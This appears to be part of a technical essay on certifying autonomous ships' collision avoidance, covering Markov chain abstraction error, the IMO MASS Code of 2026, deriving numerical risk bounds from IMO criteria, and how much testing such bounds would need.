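Althoff and Mergel (2011), in *Comparison of Markov Chain Abstraction and Monte Carlo Simulation*, measured the error from dividing continuous motion into cells. They predicted where a car on a road would be after five seconds, using a Markov chain in which each state is a cell that covers a range of positions and speeds. They compared the chain with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the equations of motion many times with random inputs and counts the outcomes. They treated the result of ten million such runs as the correct answer.

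Their error measure depends on cell size, so the table converts it to the share of probability that each method assigns to the wrong cells.

| Method | Cells of 5 m and 2 m/s | Cells of 1.25 m and 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 11% | 1.4% |
| Monte Carlo, average for 10,000 runs | 1.3% | 2.7% |

The chain's error arises because the chain records only which cell the car is in. At every step, the program treats the car as equally likely to be anywhere in that cell, even if it has just crossed the edge. The predicted positions therefore spread out more than they should, and this error builds up with each step. Smaller cells reduce it, but the finer grid has 38,400 cells instead of 2,400. The Monte Carlo error comes from the limited number of runs and grows with smaller cells because fewer runs end in each one.

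Simulation was clearly better for estimating the probability of a crash with a slower car ahead. Even 100 or 1,000 runs gave accurate results, while the coarse chain did poorly. A crash depends on a gap of a few metres, but the chain's five-metre cells are about as long as a car. Althoff and Mergel conclude that Markov chains are preferable for predicting where other vehicles will be, and simulation for estimating collision risk, which the ship's requirements limit.

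These percentages don't transfer directly to the ship. Althoff and Mergel calculated their transition probabilities from equations and assumed an even spread within each cell. Testers who count real transitions get averages that reflect where ships actually are within a situation, which is why the merged chain was nearly right from Clear. But the ship's grid divides time to collision into only two values, and nobody has measured how much that reduces accuracy.

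Later work has tried to put a limit on the error instead of measuring it case by case. Banse and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the difference between the chain's probabilities and the true ones for any chosen length of memory. Their method requires a system that settles into a steady long-run pattern, so it doesn't carry over directly to a chain with a failure state, where the only long-run pattern is to have failed. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a way to simplify a large Markov decision process. It treats the details lost in the simplification as the moves of a separate player, which gives a lower and an upper limit on the true probability. If the two limits are too far apart, the modeller splits some of the states and tries again.

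An engineer with a test log can look for the problem without this theory by sorting each row's transitions by the previous situation. In the Near example, the merged chain predicts that a quarter of visits end after one step, but none do, because the other vessel must always pass first. If the chain were right, the chance of seeing no such short visit in 20 would be 0.3%. Twenty encounters are therefore enough to show that Near needs splitting, even if the ship hasn't failed in any of them.

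## The IMO code of 2026 and the evidence a certifier would need

International shipping rules assume that a ship has a crew on board. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes these rules, adopted a supplement for ships that operate autonomously or by remote control. This supplement, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers cargo ships. It is non-mandatory, so each government decides whether to apply it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives 500 gross tonnage as the lower size limit, though IMO invites governments to apply the code to smaller ships where practicable.

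IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes the code as goal-based, meaning it sets out what a ship has to achieve and leaves the method to the designer. To avoid collisions, for example, the ship should act in time, follow the COLREGs and not create another intolerable risk by its manoeuvre, but the designer decides how it detects other vessels and picks the manoeuvre. Only the part on ship functions is goal-based. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) describes the rest, including approval and operating limits, as prescriptive.

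The code's general standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The code contains no numerical probability for collisions or any other failure. It defines intolerable risk as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, which doesn't give an engineer the numerical bound needed for a model checker.

A certifier who wants a number could start from the accident record of conventional ships. But "expected" could refer to a ship that follows every rule or to an average ship, and the two may differ a good deal. The record also omits accidents that go unreported. For this reason, *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024), a proposal to IMO by Germany and the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), recommends that risk models normally give a higher risk than historical data do. Under the code, an autonomous ship logs enough to reconstruct its whole operation,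 so its minor collisions would come to light where a crewed ship's might not, and comparing it with the raw record would make it look less safe than it is.

IMO expects to adopt a binding code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. In the meantime, governments are to collect experience with the voluntary code, under a framework that the committee deferred to its December 2026 session. The classification society DNV notes in its summary, *IMO MSC 111* (2026), that this phase need not be complete before IMO adopts the binding code. The working group's planned tasks include a reporting template. Methods based on counting need ships to report how many encounters they had as well as their collisions, because nobody can calculate a failure probability from collisions alone.

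### Operating limits, fallback and tests

The code uses "operational design domain" for the limits of an individual system, such as the one that avoids collisions, and "Operational Envelope" for the limits of the whole ship. A system can leave its domain without taking the ship outside the envelope, for instance if one sensor fails and another can replace it. The envelope should include traffic conditions, and IMO's example is a limit of "X" ships within six nautical miles. The "low" and "high" traffic densities in the grid of Vázquez and colleagues would need similar figures before a certifier could use them.

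When a ship can't stay within its envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state. The designer has to assess the risk of each fallback state, make it possible to test the response, and plan the ship's return to normal operation. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time.

The crash stop that Vázquez and colleagues propose could be one of these states, with their software deciding when to enter it. The owner would first have to assess its risks and plan the restart, which their Markov chain does not include. Switching to a different controller at sea is also a problem because, under the code, a software update that may affect a system's stability can require a new survey. The owner would presumably have to get every controller approved before the voyage.

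The code lists several risk-assessment methods but requires none of them. One standard it cites, IEC/ISO 31010, catalogues techniques including Markov analysis, so a Markov chain of situations would not be an unusual submission. The owner has to justify the form of the results and agree on it with the government whose flag the ship flies.

The owner also submits a plan for verification and validation, which should cover unexpected inputs, the system's reaction to faults, and the fallback states. IMO recommends simulations or model tests before a full-scale test, but simulation should not replace full-scale testing. A government can issue a provisional certificate for a set period and area, so the ship can operate while its tests continue.

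The code requires logs to be stored for at least 30 days. A ship that changes situation 10,000 times a year would make only about 820 changes in that time, spread over all its situations. An engineer who wants to estimate transition probabilities from the logs would have to keep them much longer.

Governments can authorise classification societies, which inspect ships and write technical rules for them, to issue the certificates. For software, the code refers to E22, a rule on computer-based systems shared by the members of the societies' association. E22 sorts systems into three categories by how serious the consequences of a failure would be, and requires more testing and documentation for higher categories. Steering and propulsion control are in the highest. Because the category doesn't depend on how likely a failure is, an owner could satisfy E22 without calculating a probability of collision.

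### From an accepted risk to a bound

IMO does publish numerical risk criteria, but for use in formal safety assessment, its method for weighing proposed rules. IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) traces the method to a British submission in 1993, and IMO approved the first guidelines in 2002. The guidelines put the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for a crew member and 1 in 10,000 for a passenger or a person ashore. They treat a risk below one in a million as negligible. Between these levels, the risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until further measures would cost too much for what they achieve.

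These figures limit deaths per person, so an engineer needs further assumptions to get a limit on collisions per ship. Suppose a few crew members remain on board all year, collisions may account for a tenth of their tolerable risk, and a collision kills a given crew member with probability 0.05. The highest tolerable collision rate is then

0.1 × 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.002 a year,

or one collision per 500 ship-years. A ship with nobody on board has no crew to protect, and the calculation would have to start from the people on other vessels.

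The rest of this example uses a rounder and stricter figure of one collision per 1,000 ship-years, which is illustrative and not an IMO limit. On a frequency scale that Germany and IACS propose for ranking hazards, such an event would count as "rare", the third-lowest of seven levels, but that rating doesn't make the hazard acceptable.

| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Tolerable collisions | 1 per 1,000 ship-years |
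| Situation changes | 10,000 per ship-year |
| Tolerable risk per change | 1 in 10 million |
| Minimum probability of success over 50 changes | 0.999995 |
| Changes without a collision needed for 95% confidence | about 30 million |
| Time one ship would need to make them | about 3,000 years |

The requirement is now `P≥0.999995 [ G≤50 ¬fail ]`. At the same 10,000 changes a year, the minimum of 0.96 used in earlier examples would allow about eight collisions a year, and the experimental limit of 0.95 on near-collisions would allow about 580.

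If engineers split the situations more finely, so that the ship changes situation 20,000 times a year, the same yearly risk becomes 1 in 20 million per change, even though the ship is no safer. A certifier should therefore set the target per year and let the engineers convert it to a per-change target for their own set of situations.

Applying the converted bound to every starting situation can also rule out a ship whose yearly risk the certifier accepts, because the target is an average over the year and some situations are more dangerous than others. Suppose the invented ship's chain takes 10,000 steps a year. It spends about 5% of them in Close, so it meets the yearly target exactly if its risk there is about 1.94 in a million per step. Its probability of failure within 50 steps is then 4.9 in a million from Clear and 6.9 in a million from Close. The requirement allows 5 in a million,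 so the ship violates it when it starts in Close.

To avoid this, the certifier could apply the target to the whole year's mix of situations and use the results for individual situations only to decide where to improve the ship. But an average can hide a serious danger in a rare situation, so a separate, looser limit for each situation would still be sensible.

### Getting by with fewer than 30 million changes

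A hundred ships would need 30 years to make 30 million changes, and their software would be unlikely to stay the same for that long. Germany and IACS acknowledge more generally that extremely remote events often require larger samples or longer observation than are available, but they still want analysts to keep such events in the assessment.

Splitting the risk into parts that testers can measure separately reduces the amount of testing. Suppose one change in 1,000 brings the ship into a close encounter, and every collision begins with a close encounter. To meet the target of one collision in 10 million changes, at most one close encounter in 10,000 may end in a collision. Testers can create as many close encounters as they need in a simulator, and about 30,000 simulated encounters without a collision would support that limit at 95% confidence. They need data from real traffic to estimate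 how often close encounters occur. Twenty ships would have about 200 in a year, enough to estimate the frequency to within about 15%.

A chain of situations does the same thing with more parts. The saving is real, but it depends on the simulator correctly modelling what happens in one close encounter in 10,000. Collisions that rare may involve a radar fault coinciding with another captain's mistake, or something the simulator's designers never included. Thirty thousand runs of a simulator that leaves out radar faults provide no evidence about them. This is a good reason for IMO's insistence on full-scale tests, although there will be far too few tests to measure the probability of such collisions.

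### Using the result in a safety case

The documents an owner submits under the code amount to a safety case. A model-checking result could support several parts of it, and some uses need much less accurate probabilities than others.

Ranking hazards is probably the least demanding use of a Markov chain. The code's risk assessment should cover hazards throughout the ship's operating limits, and a chain can identify situations that are dangerous mainly because of what tends to follow them. If failures are rare and every failure probability in the table is three times too high, the computed risks are also about three times too high, but their order stays almost the same. Errors that affect only some rows can change the order, so the certifier needs to know how many observations each row is based on. The owner should also list the situations that no test reached, since the ranking omits them.

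The same chain could help set the traffic limit. An engineer could calculate the yearly risk with at most three, four or five ships within six nautical miles and propose the highest limit that meets the target. Because the vessel can't stop more ships from approaching, the chain would also have to include the fallback state and its risks.

When the owner compares two controllers, errors in the traffic data affect both and partly cancel out. The comparison is fair only if both controllers faced the same encounters. But to decide whether the better one is worth its price, the owner needs the actual risks, not just their ranking.

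Germany and IACS proposed that IMO treat a safety measure as worthwhile if it costs no more than $8.7 million per death averted, up from $3 million. Suppose a new controller halves the risk from one collision per 1,000 ship-years to one per 2,000, and one person dies for every ten collisions. Over 25 years it averts 0.00125 deaths per ship, which justifies spending about $11,000. If the chain overstates both collision rates by a factor of ten, the justified amount is only about $1,100, although the new controller is still twice as safe. (Avoided damage to ships and cargo would justify some further spending.)

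Tracing a requirement back to test data depends more on good records than on accurate probabilities. Under the code, a test report should show how the results relate to the design documents and the verification plan. For a Markov chain, a reviewer should be able to trace a violated requirement to the situation responsible, then to that situation's row in the table and the test runs behind it. Each run needs a record of the software version, the observation interval and whether the situation came from the ship's sensors or from known positions. If the software changed during the tests, the row combines results from two controllers, and its failure probability may be wrong for both.

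Whatever the result is used for, the certifier should see it compared with evidence that didn't go into the table. Germany and IACS recommend this for risk models in general. Collisions are too rare for such a comparison, but the chain also predicts common events. If it predicts 80 close encounters in the first months under a provisional certificate and the ship has 130, the difference is far too large to be chance. Either the table is wrong or the traffic has changed, and the certifier has little reason to trust the computed collision risk until the engineers find out which.

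### Should a certifier insist on a number?

The argument for a numerical bound is that the owner has to define a failure, choose a period and state how often the ship meets each situation. Some weak requirements then become obvious, such as a success requirement of 0.96 that allows eight collisions a year. A numerical claim can also be shown to be wrong later. If a fleet with a claimed rate of one collision per 1,000 ship-years has two in its first 100 ship-years, either the claim is false or something with a probability of about 1 in 200 has happened. Nobody can test "the safety expected of a conventional ship" in this way without first agreeing on a rate for conventional ships.

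Critics of numerical bounds can reply that a figure such as 0.999995 rests mainly on assumptions, even though it looks like a measurement. With so few failures to count, the result depends on the simulator, the choice of situations and the engineers' prior beliefs. An owner whose ship narrowly misses the bound therefore has a strong incentive to revise the assumptions before trying to improve the ship. A bound can also lead engineers to concentrate on the dangers in the table. Better detection of drifting containers would make the ship safer, but it would not improve the computed probability if the Markov chain doesn't include encounters with them.

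Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different kinds of failure. A bound is most useful where the ship's own tests could show that the ship fails to meet it. For example, a certifier could require that the ship come too close to another vessel at most once in 1,000 changes. One ship could support this at 95% confidence by completing 3,000 changes without coming too close. That would take about four months, which might fit within the period of a provisional certificate. A much safer ship, with a true rate of one in 20,000, would pass this test 86% of the time.

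No test of that length can support a bound on collisions. The yearly target still belongs in the safety case, because the certifier can compare it with the fleet's record as ship-years accumulate. But when the ship first enters service, the evidence that it will meet the target has to come mostly from its design, its independent safeguards and its behaviour in full-scale tests. A computed probability of 0.999995 adds little to that evidence unless the owner can also show how much it changes when the doubtful entries in the table change.
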